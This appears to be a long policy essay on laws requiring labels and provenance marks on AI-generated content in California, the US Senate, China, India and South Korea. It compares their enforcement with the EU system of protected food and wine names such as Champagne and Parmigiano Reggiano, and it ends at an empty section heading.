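California's legislature passed its act in 2024 as SB 942. A second bill, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers. The version that took effect in August covered generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required providers to embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems created. The disclosure had to identify the provider and the system,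 give the time of creation, and include a unique identifier. Providers also had to offer a free public tool that could detect it.

They also had to offer users a visible label, but users could decline it. California never required anyone to show viewers that content was AI-made, so a user who wanted to pass off a fake as real could leave the label off.

That option ended after eight weeks, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30. The law took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes.

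| | From August 2, 2026 | From September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | More than one million monthly users | Any system open to the public in California |
| Public tool | The provider's own detection tool | A "disclosure verification tool", possibly a third party's |
| Visible label | Provider must offer it | No requirement |
| Hidden disclosure | Required | Required where technically feasible; must also state whether the system created or altered the content |
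| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | The same |
| Who may sue | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsels | The same |

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote both SB 942 and SB 1000, argued that a visible label sends a "binary signal" and leads viewers to assume that anything without one is authentic (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1000*, bill analysis, 2026). The concern is reasonable while so much AI content goes unlabeled, but the change also removed the only part of the providers' duties that a viewer could have noticed without a tool.

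The analysis describes California's approach as a three-step plan to mark all AI content as fake, mark much real content as real, and display both marks prominently online. Cameras and phones first produced for sale there in 2028 or later must embed a record of origin by default. If most real photographs eventually carried such a record, viewers could treat a missing one as some evidence that an image is not a real photograph.

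SB 1000 also changed what happens when a licensee disables a generator's hidden disclosure. A provider that knows of this must end the license or send a notice within 72 hours. If the licensee doesn't fix the problem or stop using the system, the provider must report it to the Attorney General. However, the provider has no duty to monitor its licensees, so it can avoid these obligations by not checking whether the disclosure still works.

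### Platform duties from January 2027

From January 1, 2027, the act also applies to social media platforms, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. Newsom signed the current wording, AB 2713, on the same day as SB 1000. According to the text on CalMatters (2026), these platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data and clearly show users whether the data identifies the content as AI-generated. They must also let users inspect the data, and they may not knowingly remove it.

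This addresses some of the failures that Indicator found in March, particularly on Instagram. Platforms will no longer be free to ignore a mark in a recognized format or keep it for internal use. But they need not act on data that neither comply nor work with a widely adopted standard. The act also doesn't require them to run software that estimates whether unmarked content is AI-made, so a fake that lost its marks before reaching the platform can still appear without any notice.

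Also from January, sites must not knowingly offer downloads of generative AI systems that don't add the hidden disclosure. The rule matters because people can avoid the marks a commercial service would add by running a downloaded generator on their own computers.

### Who may sue in California, and for how much

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that California's AI Transparency Act gives private parties no right of action, so only public lawyers can sue. This was a choice, since lawmakers have allowed private suits elsewhere. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that one law from the 2026 session, on companion chatbots, lets harmed children and their parents sue. The session's other AI and privacy bills leave enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General. Enforcement of the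 Transparency Act still doesn't depend on a single office, because many city and county lawyers can sue and recover their costs if they win.

Each day of violation counts separately, so a provider that offered no tool for a year would owe about $1.8 million if the court counted one violation a day. That would be a small sum for Google or Meta, but it could ruin a hobbyist. Since September, the act has covered hobbyists whose generators are open to the public. The act doesn't say whether each unmarked image is a separate violation. If courts decided it is, the penalties for a popular generator could be enormous.

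### The August 2026 detector test

In August, Indicator and WITNESS, a nonprofit that helps people use video to defend human rights, checked whether providers had built the tools the new laws call for. They chose thirteen companies whose traffic exceeded California's threshold of one million. These included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, image generators such as Midjourney, the avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno.

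Indicator wrote that the other seven companies' lack of a public detector was "in seeming contravention" of their legal obligations. The researchers ran 243 tests, and only one of the six detectors recognized every image from its own company's generator. This task was much easier than general detection, because each detector only had to find marks that its own company had added.

The missing tools were more clearly a problem under California's law than under the EU's. California required a tool from August 2, whereas the AI Act gave existing systems until December and requires only that output be detectable. The commitment to provide a detector comes from the Code. A company might have had a tool that the researchers didn't find, but a public detector that specialists can't find is of little use to anyone else. SB 1000 has since allowed providers to direct users to a suitable third-party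 tool, so some of the seven may now comply without having built their own.

The test also shows that outsiders need few resources to check compliance with this duty. Two small organizations were able to detect violations within weeks, so the chance of punishment depends almost entirely on whether a government lawyer decides to sue.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

It is unclear whether any authority has opened a case under either law. Jarovsky's article of December 2 describes the EU fines but mentions no company that has paid one. This is only weak evidence that no case has been opened, since authorities often investigate for months before announcing anything, and a suit by a California city or county could attract little attention.

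Even if no cases have been brought, it is too early to conclude that the laws won't be enforced. The EU's marking duty has applied to older generators only since December 2, and California's platform duties haven't started. SB 1000 also gave California's lawyers a reason to wait. Under the text on CalMatters (2026), a suit filed before September 30 cannot continue if the conduct is lawful under the new version. A city attorney who had sued in August over a missing detection tool might have lost the case because of the amendment. The first half of 2027 will be a better test of enforcement, particularly if companies still lack detection tools, since anyone can check whether those exist.

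### Free speech and compelled labels

In the United States, a mandatory label is also compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. States have the most freedom to require disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Outside advertising, a state that compels speech usually has to show that the requirement is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

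The size of a required notice can decide whether it survives a court challenge. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against notices that California required from pregnancy centers. One of them would have had to appear in as many as 13 languages, which could drown out a center's own message.

California's laws on deceptive election material faced the same problem. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video that used a cloned voice to make Kamala Harris appear to call herself a "diversity hire". That September the state enacted AB 2839, which banned distributing certain deceptively altered election material, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such material around elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris video as a parody, sued.

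In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839. The law allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The same month, he struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

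The AI Transparency Act looks easier to defend. It requires providers to supply factual data about origin that viewers see only if they look for it, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a post is deceptive. The platform duties are more open to challenge, on free-speech grounds, under Section 230 or both, because they dictate what a platform must display next to its users' posts.

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1050, which requires a clear disclosure in ads that prominently feature a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated human who is not recognizable as any real person. New York passed a similar law in 2025, but it leaves out audio-only ads, which California's includes (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The ad industry argued that California's law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech" (MediaPost, *Gov. Newsom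 Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads*, 2026). This objection seems weaker than Kohls's, because a short factual label on an ad is close to what *Zauderer* allows.

### The Senate's AI Labeling Act of 2026

The *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), a US Senate bill from Brian Schatz, would go further than California's law. Providers would have to add both a visible label and a machine-readable one, and platforms would have to identify any content that carried the machine-readable label. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

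The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the duty to label by treating a missing label as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC could also publish technical standards, and a company that followed them would count as complying. This would give companies certainty, but if the standards were weak, the FTC could do little about marks that met them and still failed in practice.

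Separate clauses on label tampering prohibit knowingly adding false information about a file's origin in order to deceive, knowingly distributing AI content without its required label for financial gain, and selling tools designed to remove labels. Someone who crops off a label out of curiosity and earns nothing from the picture, as Weber apparently did, might violate none of these clauses unless they also lied about where it came from.

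The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue over tampering. They could seek up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or up to $25,000 for each violation. A court could triple the award for a repeat offense within three years, and could reduce it if the violator had no reason to know they were breaking the law.

The bill also allows private lawsuits, but only by AI providers and platforms harmed by tampering. For example, an AI company could sue someone who put its mark on a real photograph, and would have the technical records to prove it. However, these companies have shown limited interest in labels so far, and they couldn't use this clause against a provider or platform that failed to label. Neither a news photographer who lost a sale to an unlabeled fake nor the person shown in it could sue under the bill.

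## China and India: making platforms answer for missing labels

Chinese law gives labeling duties to the company that runs an AI generator, the app store that distributes it, the platform that shows its output and the person who uploads that output. The EU's AI Act gives platforms no such duty, and California's law won't cover them until January 2027. China's rules took effect on September 1, 2025, and the authorities have since announced several rounds of penalties. India followed in February 2026 with a different threat, the loss of platforms' legal immunity.

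### What China's labeling measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rules in March 2025 with three other government bodies. The rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), distinguish explicit labels, which users can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in a file's metadata.

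Generators must add both a visible and a hidden label. Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog, explains that the visible label is compulsory for content that could mislead or confuse the public. It goes on the image itself, on or around a video, or beside the text, and any file a user downloads must contain it too. An audio clip can carry the letters "AI" in Morse code. The hidden label, stored in the metadata, gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Users may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the hidden one must stay. The provider must first remind these users of their duty to label the content, and then keep a log for at least six months.

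App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if so, check its labeling materials. Uploaders must declare AI-made content. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools to do so. Weber's cropping of the Maduro picture might have broken that rule, although he could have argued that his experiment wasn't malicious.

Platforms must check each upload's metadata, and the notice they show depends on what they find.

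| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-made | This is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares AI use | This may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of generation | This is suspected AI-generated content |

In all three cases, the platform must also write its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata. That should help when somebody downloads a video from one site and posts it on another, which is how the fake explosion clip on YouTube lost its label, though a screen recording would still get around the requirement.

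The rule on "suspected" notices doesn't require platforms to run detection software. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the CAC, explained that the agency didn't make detection mandatory because many platforms lack the capacity. It required metadata and only encouraged watermarks for the same reason, although Yu acknowledged that the industry considers watermarks robust. A fake stripped of its marks therefore has a fair chance of appearing without a label, as it does under California's platform rules.

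### Penalties from November 2025 to November 2026

The Measures contain no fines of their own and refer the authorities to other laws. The CAC began acting on inadequate labels before the Measures took effect. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that a crackdown on AI misuse from April to June 2025 removed over 960,000 items and closed nearly 3,700 accounts, but the crackdown also covered face-swapping and voice cloning. The first known action under the Measures came on November 25, 2025, when the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals for mobile apps that had failed to label AI content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* records the decision.

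The totals announced in 2026 are much larger, but they cover very different offenses.

| Reported in 2026 | Accounts penalized | Other totals | Offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 13,421 | 543,000 items removed | Missing AI labels, mixed with fabrication and impersonation |
| April | None reported | Three ByteDance services | Missing AI labels |
| May | 98,000 | None reported | Reports differ |
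| July | 21,000 | 241,000 videos removed; 1.275 million labels corrected or added | Missing or wrong labels on short videos, including staged scenes |
| September | 49,000 | 5.61 million items removed; 2,400 sites and apps | Mostly harmful AI content |
| November | 3,961 | 47,000 items removed | Impersonation of public figures |

The February campaign is the best evidence that China punishes missing labels on a large scale. TechNode, a technology news site, reported that the campaign targeted AI content published without proper labels. But the violations also included invented incidents and impersonation, and without a breakdown there is no way to tell how many accounts would have been punished for a missing label alone.

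The April action was clearly about labels. The CAC named three services run by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that had not put effective labeling in place, Reuters reported. They were the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the companion app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng AI (also called Dreamina). Officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the people responsible, but gave no details of those penalties.

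The 98,000 accounts reported in May are harder to classify. Asia Business Daily's *China Expands Crackdown and Sanctions in All-Out War Against Illegal AI Content* says they posted news and information without disclosing their sources, and that many of them had hidden their use of AI. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an entry in an incident database, says all of them had posted unlabeled AI content. The newspaper's account is third-hand, via Yonhap and China Daily. The OECD summary is labeled as machine-written, so its narrower description deserves little weight on its own.

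The July figures come from a separate drive on short-video labels that began in May. In CCTV News' *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), the CAC listed accounts that had posted staged scenes without labeling them as fiction. One group had filmed a "single father" delivering takeout with a child, and another had invented a Bentley owner who rescued stranded newlyweds. AI isn't mentioned in any of the listed cases. Some of the 1.275 million corrected labels may have been for AI-made videos, but the published figures don't show how many.

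By September the CAC was reporting on a wider campaign. The cases in China.org.cn's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) include fake disaster footage, violent videos, sexual content in AI apps and software that runs fake accounts. Many of these posts probably lacked a label too, but the CAC did not list that as the offense. The same is true of the November cases in Xinhua's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), in which people used cloned celebrity faces and voices to sell goods.

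China penalizes missing AI labels, but the number of people it has penalized for that alone is unknown and probably far below the headline totals. The clearest cases, in November 2025 and April 2026, were against services. Individual users seem to be penalized mainly when they also deceive, impersonate or offend someone.

### Why platforms comply

An AI company in China must submit its labeling materials to the CAC when it files its algorithms or goes through a safety assessment, so oversight begins before any violation. A mandatory national standard sets the technical requirements, and it has almost the force of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. App stores also check apps. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo all retested apps already in their stores during the 2026 campaign, and an app removed from those stores loses most of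 its new users.

If a service still fails to comply, the regulator can summon its managers and publish its name. Trivium China's *CAC names and shames ByteDance over AI labeling* (2026) describes the April announcement as a case of this. According to TechNode, the measures also included stricter accountability for responsible staff, which gives individual managers a personal reason to comply. Services that refuse to correct a problem can face fines, removal from app stores or closure.

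In the deterrence condition, the benefit b of leaving off labels is fairly small for a company like ByteDance, whose income doesn't depend on passing off AI videos as real. Even a small chance of losing permission to operate in its home market outweighs that benefit, so the formal penalty for a first offense can be mild. A throwaway account that earns money from fake disasters has more to gain and less to lose, which may explain why the campaigns against individuals keep finding more such accounts.

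The Chinese state also has its own reason to enforce labeling, which is to control information. Yu wrote that the system should establish what content is AI-made, who generated it and where, and he listed national security among its aims. Platforms bear much of the cost of checking.

### How much Chinese AI content carries a label

Yu reported that in the first four months the main generators labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and that platforms such as Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo added notices to more than 220 million. The generators' total is almost 700 times larger, but most of what a chatbot writes never gets posted, so the gap doesn't mean that platforms missed the rest. Neither figure gives a labeling rate, and neither does TikTok's count of 1.3 billion labeled videos.

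Penalty counts have the same weakness. If people post n AI-made items, a share c of them carry a label, and the authorities catch a share q of the others, then

penalties = n × (1 − c) × q

Suppose that users post 10 million AI videos on each of two platforms. The first platform labels 90 percent and catches 10 percent of the remaining 1 million. The second labels 50 percent and catches 2 percent of the remaining 5 million. Each reports 100,000 penalties.

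An audit like Indicator's would show how consistently Chinese platforms label AI content, but it is unclear whether anyone has published one. The closest substitute is a survey of internet users that Yu cited. A month after the rules took effect, 76.4 percent said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60 percent found them effective as a warning. The body that ran the survey also oversees the technical standards for labeling, and respondents can't tell how many labels are missing. The survey is still some evidence that labels became much more common.

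There are also signs that compliance is incomplete. Yu wrote in February that mainstream services had "largely complied", but less than three months later the CAC found that three products from one of the country's biggest technology companies had not. Yu also described the next stage as moving from "basic implementation" to something more comprehensive.

*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a Chinese law journal article, also criticizes the design, arguing that the Measures give different parties overlapping duties, apply inconsistent standards and lack rules on remedies. The lack of remedies matters most for the "suspected" label, because a photographer whose real picture gets that label has no clear right under the Measures to have it removed, and the platform risks more by leaving a label off than by adding one wrongly.

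### Labels and censorship

The main objection to China's approach is that the same powers serve censorship, and the regulator's own announcements support this objection. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the four-month campaign that began in April 2026 covered AI-made disinformation and also "digital swill", a term for content with muddled logic, harmful values or distorted cultural narratives. The accounts punished by September included some that had used AI to rework *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*. A label wouldn't have prevented the punishment, because the CAC objected to how they had changed the characters.

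In June, Chinese authorities closed accounts over AI-made stories and videos about the military. OECD's *China Cracks Down on AI-Generated Military Misinformation* (2026) summarizes the grounds as misleading the public, damaging the reputation of military personnel and undermining morale. Some of those stories may well have been false, but a government that can close an account for undermining morale can also use that power against accurate criticism.

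The hidden label adds to this concern. It names the generator and gives the item a reference number, which a provider that keeps records could probably connect to a user. Police could use that connection to find a satirist as easily as a fraudster.

Other countries could copy the three kinds of notice or the app-store check without any of this. The leverage would be harder to copy because it comes largely from the state's power to decide which online services may operate, and few democracies would want to give a regulator that much discretion over media companies.

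### India: immunity in return for checking

India has tied platforms' legal immunity to AI labeling. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act shields platforms from liability for what users post, as long as the platforms exercise due diligence. Amended rules made AI labeling part of that diligence on February 20, 2026, ten days after the government published them.

India's rules, as described in Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), cover audio and visual content that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real, but not good-faith editing such as color adjustment. Services that offer AI tools must add a prominent label and permanent metadata to lawful output. Platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether content is AI-made, use technical measures to verify the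 answer, and label confirmed AI content. A platform that knowingly permits unlabeled AI content, or fails to act on it, counts as having failed in its due diligence. The government told Parliament in July that noncompliant platforms lose their Section 79 protection, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

India stands apart in requiring large platforms to verify what uploaders tell them. A grocer in the United States, by contrast, can often rely on a supplier's written guaranty that food is properly labeled. YouTube lets creators overrule most of its automatic labels, which seems hard to reconcile with India's requirement unless YouTube checks the creators' answers in some other way.

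A platform that loses immunity could face claims from people harmed by a post, rather than a fine, so what it pays depends on what the post did. It risks almost nothing by leaving a talking-cat video unlabeled, because nobody has a claim, but it could face a large claim over a fake video that ruins a business. The pressure to label is therefore greatest where labels matter most, and injured people can help enforce the rule, which they can't do under California's law. But they still need a legal claim over the content itself, which a viewer who was merely fooled usually lacks.

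The arrangement also encourages platforms to be overcautious, because they can lose their immunity by missing a fake but risk little by labeling or removing a real video. The rules also cut the time for obeying government and court takedown orders from 36 hours to three, which adds to the pressure. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warns that platforms may turn to automated systems that remove parody and political commentary along with deepfakes.

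An article on the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's site, raises the more basic objection that Section 79 protects platforms because they passively carry what others post, and a platform that checks and labels every video is no longer passive. The government responds by counting these steps as due diligence. That may settle the point in practice, but a platform would want a court to confirm it before relying on it.

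The label requirements have kept changing. The October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least 10 percent of an image, but the final rules require only that it be prominent. In April 2026 the ministry proposed that the label stay visible throughout a video, as summarized in Vision IAS's *Constant AI Labelling, Lasting Pain* (2026).

It is unclear whether any platform has lost its immunity over a missing label. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026) reports that the government at first gave companies time to integrate the technology, on the understanding that they could show it worked when asked. But at a closed meeting five days after the rules took effect, the ministry's top civil servant told platforms they should have started work when the draft came out, according to MediaNama (2026). The government was still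 issuing advice in November, when it sent streaming services and news sites an advisory that included AI-generated content among nine areas needing more care, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026).

### South Korea: a year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act has required labels on AI-generated content since January 2026, with fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government has suspended investigations and fines for at least the first year, according to *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* (Moon, 2026), which reports on a law firm's seminar for game companies. F in the deterrence condition is therefore zero until January 2027 at the earliest.

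The delay gives companies time to work out what the law means, and many seem to need it. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to Jo (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Game companies, for example, asked whether a screenshot needs a label if part of the scenery is AI-made. One lawyer at the seminar, Jeong Ho-seon, thought a general notice on the loading screen would be enough.

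The Act covers companies that develop AI or build services on it. People who only use those services don't have to label content, and neither does a studio that uses a commercial image generator only for internal design work. Foreign companies above certain thresholds, such as a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative, so the authorities will have someone to contact when the grace period ends.

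Social media and streaming platforms fall outside the labeling duty. Hong (2026), in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…"별도 법률로 규율해야*, reports that Park Ji-yeon, head of a law firm's technology and media group, pointed to this gap at a November seminar because these platforms are where AI-made content spreads. According to the article's headline, a separate law should cover them.

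## Champagne and Parmigiano Reggiano: protected names in the European Union

A French law of 1905 punished merchants who lied about where a wine came from, but like South Korea's labeling law it had a gap, because nobody had yet drawn the boundaries of Champagne. Vine disease and poor harvests had left the region short of grapes, and some merchants brought in cheaper ones from the Loire and the south of France and sold the wine as Champagne. In January 1911, after the harvest had almost completely failed, growers broke into the cellars of merchants they suspected and threw barrels into the river Marne.

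The government had already drawn a boundary in 1908, but it left out the Aube, a neighboring area whose growers had long supplied the same merchants. Growers on both sides fought over the boundary because a reserved name gets its value from excluding other producers. Those in the Aube protested too, and when the Senate backed scrapping the boundary in April 1911, growers in the Marne rioted again and the government sent troops.

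A 1919 law let French courts decide who could use a place name, but some growers inside the boundaries then planted inferior vines that yielded more. In 1935 France created the controlled appellation, a name reserved for wine that meets rules on grapes, yields and methods as well as place, and set up a national body to oversee the system. Champagne received its appellation in 1936. European wine law adopted this approach in 1970, and a 1992 regulation extended it to food.

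The current law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1143*, adopted by the European Parliament and Council in 2024, protects geographical indications (GIs) for wine, spirits and agricultural products. GIs are names for products whose quality or reputation comes from a particular place. Champagne and Parmigiano Reggiano belong to the strictest category, the protected designation of origin, which requires every stage of production to take place in the region. Nobody owns such a name, and any producer in the area may use it on a product that meets the rules. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-backed labels drive €75b in sales but face online challenges*, products with protected names account for about €75 billion in sales.

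### One wheel, from dairy to shop

The European Commission's *Guidance document on controls of geographical indications and traditional specialities guaranteed* (2026) describes the checks that apply to every protected product. A dairy that wants to make Parmigiano Reggiano must first notify the authorities, who keep a list of producers. Joining is voluntary, but dairies that join must accept inspections.

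Inspectors work from the product specification, the registered document that says where and how producers must make the product. The Parmigiano Reggiano specification limits production to Parma, Reggio Emilia, Modena and parts of Bologna and Mantua. The milk must be raw and come from cows fed mainly on local fodder. The specification forbids silage and additives and requires the cheese to age for at least 12 months. The Commission advises producers to write requirements that an inspector can verify, because vague ones are open to dispute.

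On the day a wheel of Parmigiano Reggiano is made, the dairy presses a numbered plate of casein, a milk protein, into it. The mold prints the cheese's name in dots around the rind, with the dairy's number and the month and year of production. The makers' consortium supplies both plates and molds, so nobody can mark an extra wheel without obtaining an extra plate or forging one.

Numbered marks also let inspectors compare what went into a dairy with what came out, a check known as a mass balance. A wheel takes about 550 liters of milk. If a dairy's delivery notes show 1.1 million liters from approved farms, that is enough for about 2,000 wheels. If the dairy used 2,300 plates, some of the milk probably came from somewhere else. Inspectors usually arrive unannounced, and they may also check the feed at the farms. A dairy that also makes ordinary cheese may have to show that it stores the two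 kinds of milk separately. Paperwork can't reveal every violation. It took a laboratory test to show that someone had heated the milk for Fiore Sardo.

A certification body carries out these inspections on the state's behalf. Dairies pay its fees, but Italy authorizes only one body for each protected name, so a dairy cannot switch to a more lenient one. The authority that delegated the work supervises the body, which must also be accredited under an international standard.

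After 12 months, experts tap every wheel of Parmigiano Reggiano with a small hammer and listen for cracks and hollows. A wheel that passes gets an oval brand burned into its rind. If a wheel fails, the experts remove the marks and the dairy can sell it only as ordinary cheese. The dairy loses the extra value of the name even if it did nothing dishonest, so it has good reason to find mistakes early.

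Champagne goes through a similar process, with more emphasis on testing the product. EU wine law requires an annual check that includes chemical analysis and a tasting of anonymous samples.

Grating is a weak point in enforcement because it destroys the rind and its marks. The Pennsylvania companies that sold false parmesan dealt in grated cheese. The rules for Parmigiano Reggiano keep grating and packing inside the production area, where the certification body can monitor them. When a specification allows such work in another country, that country's authority must check it.

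Public inspectors make the last checks in shops, markets, restaurants and online, looking at names, symbols and sometimes composition. A producer can show them an official attestation that its product complies, or its entry on a list of approved producers.

| Step | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Daily records and tests | Dairy | Dairy |
| Inspection before sale | Certification body, under state supervision | Dairies, through fees |
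| Numbered plates and molds | Consortium | Dairies, through contributions |
| Checks in shops and online | Public inspectors | Mainly taxpayers |
| Private monitoring and lawsuits | Consortium | Dairies, through contributions |

For very small producers, these costs can exceed what they earn from the protected name. In Germany, an intermediary collects the records of many small distillers, such as those who supply Black Forest cherry brandy, runs extra checks and passes the results to the official inspectors. The Commission reports that without this arrangement, many of these distillers could no longer afford to take part.

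### Evocation, "style" and "type"

EU law protects these names against false labels, and also against imitation and "evocation", which means bringing the protected product to the buyer's mind. Adding "style", "type", "method" or "like" to a protected name does not make its use legal. Labeling a cheese "Greek Style Plain Feta" breaks the rules even though the wording makes clear that the cheese is not the Greek original.

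The EU's Court of Justice has widened the meaning of evocation over the years.

| Disputed name or image | Protected name | What the court accepted as possible evocation |
|---|---|---|
| Cambozola, a blue cheese | Gorgonzola | Part of the name and the same number of syllables |
| Glen Buchenbach, a German whisky | Scotch Whisky | A related idea, with no shared word |
| Pictures of Don Quixote on a cheese | Queso Manchego | An image alone |
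| Champanillo, a chain of Spanish tapas bars | Champagne | A similar name for a service rather than a product |

Morbier cheese has a distinctive black line through the middle. In the Morbier case, the court held that even copying a cheese's appearance can break the law if it misleads buyers.

These rules affect how difficult enforcement is as well as what it covers. A competitor who relies on ordinary law against deception may have to show that buyers were likely to be misled. Under GI law, an inspector who sees "Parmesan type" on a cheese can act on the words alone. Deciding whether an image evokes a protected name takes more judgment, and the Commission leaves national courts to weigh the cultural and factual context.

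One reasonable objection is that a ban on honest phrases protects producers rather than consumers. Someone who buys "Greek-style" cheese learns something useful from the label and probably is not cheated. The argument for the ban is that if every dairy can sell "feta-style" cheese, buyers may come to think of feta as a recipe over the decades, and the name will no longer indicate where the cheese was made. Many shoppers in the United States already understand the word that way.

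The protection also has exceptions. Cambozola is still on sale although its name evokes Gorgonzola, because its makers were using the name before the protection applied. A food company may name a product after a protected ingredient, as in ravioli with Comté, if the product contains no comparable ingredient, contains enough of the protected one to give it an essential characteristic, and states the percentage on the label. In a case about "Champagner Sorbet", a frozen dessert containing 12 percent champagne, the court ruled that the name exploited Champagne's reputation unless the dessert's taste came mainly from the champagne.

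### Why producers pay to defend a name

The average GI product sold in the EU cost 2.21 times as much as a similar product without a protected name, according to EUIPO, which used prices from 2010. The ratio was 2.71 for wine, 2.57 for spirits and 1.59 for cheese. If a protected product costs P, and m is that ratio, the part of the price that the buyer pays for the name is

P × (1 − 1/m)

This comes to about €12.60 on a €20 bottle of wine and about €7.40 on €20 worth of cheese. Genuine makers spend part of that money on better milk, longer aging and inspections. An imitator can skip those costs and keep more of the money.

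If one dairy sues an imitator, all the others gain, so each producer would prefer that somebody else paid to defend the name. Italian law addresses this by letting a recognized consortium collect contributions from every producer who uses the name, including those who haven't joined. It also regulates the consortia's market monitoring, and the consortia work with public fraud inspectors on foreign shopping sites. Champagne has a joint body for growers and merchants, the Comité Champagne, which brought the case against the Champanillo bars.

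Few producer groups are as well equipped as these two. *Study on control and enforcement rules for geographical indication (GI) protection* (Michaelsen, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared six systems for protecting origin names and found that many groups did no market monitoring, some because they lacked the money and others because they saw so little infringement that they considered it unnecessary. Sales are also very uneven, with eight of the roughly 3,400 names in EUIPO's data accounting for a quarter of the total and 41 for half. Producers of a little-known product may have a clear legal right to its name but lack the money to enforce it.

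Even a rich consortium has to choose its cases. Suppose a lawsuit costs C, the chance of winning is w, and each of the q kilograms that the imitator sells costs the genuine makers a profit of g. Counting only those lost sales, a lawsuit pays when

w × q × g > C

If a lawsuit costs €30,000 and has an 80 percent chance of success, and the lost profit is €3 a kilogram, suing is worth the money only when the imitator sells more than 12,500 kilograms. A supermarket chain could easily sell that much, but a market stall could not. A consortium may still sue a small seller to set an example or to keep the name from becoming generic, but private enforcement on its own tends to leave small offenders alone.

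### The Parmesan judgment and the duty to act

German dairies used to sell their own hard cheese as "Parmesan". After a complaint from Italian producers, the European Commission asked Germany to stop them. Germany refused, arguing that "Parmesan" had become a general word for grated hard cheese and that anyone who disagreed could go to a German court. The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice decided *Commission v Germany* (C-132/05) in February 2008.

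The court sided with the producers on the name, finding that "Parmesan" evoked Parmigiano Reggiano and that Germany had not proved the word generic. Some German makers had put Italian landscapes on their labels, which suggested that their customers still connected the cheese with Italy.

But the Commission lost the case. The court held that EU law did not require Germany to act on its own initiative against the misuse of another country's protected name. Italy was responsible for checking that Parmigiano Reggiano met its specification, and German law already let competitors and consumer associations sue. The consortium therefore had a strong right in Germany but had to find the offenders and pay for the lawsuits itself.

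A 2012 regulation changed that by requiring every member state to take administrative and judicial steps against misused names on products made or sold in its territory, wherever the genuine product comes from. Authorities must act without waiting for a complaint, which is called ex officio control. In 2022 the court enforced this duty against Denmark, which had let its dairies label cheese for export as feta. The 2024 regulation kept the duty and extended it to services and internet domain names.

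The change matters most to small producer groups. Italian inspectors can now ask German ones for help with a case that would never have justified a lawsuit, and EU law obliges the Germans to respond. The outcome still depends on the country. Eurojust's *Geographical indications* (2024) notes that some states have specific criminal penalties for misusing a GI, while others do not treat it as a crime.

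### How much of the market breaks the rules

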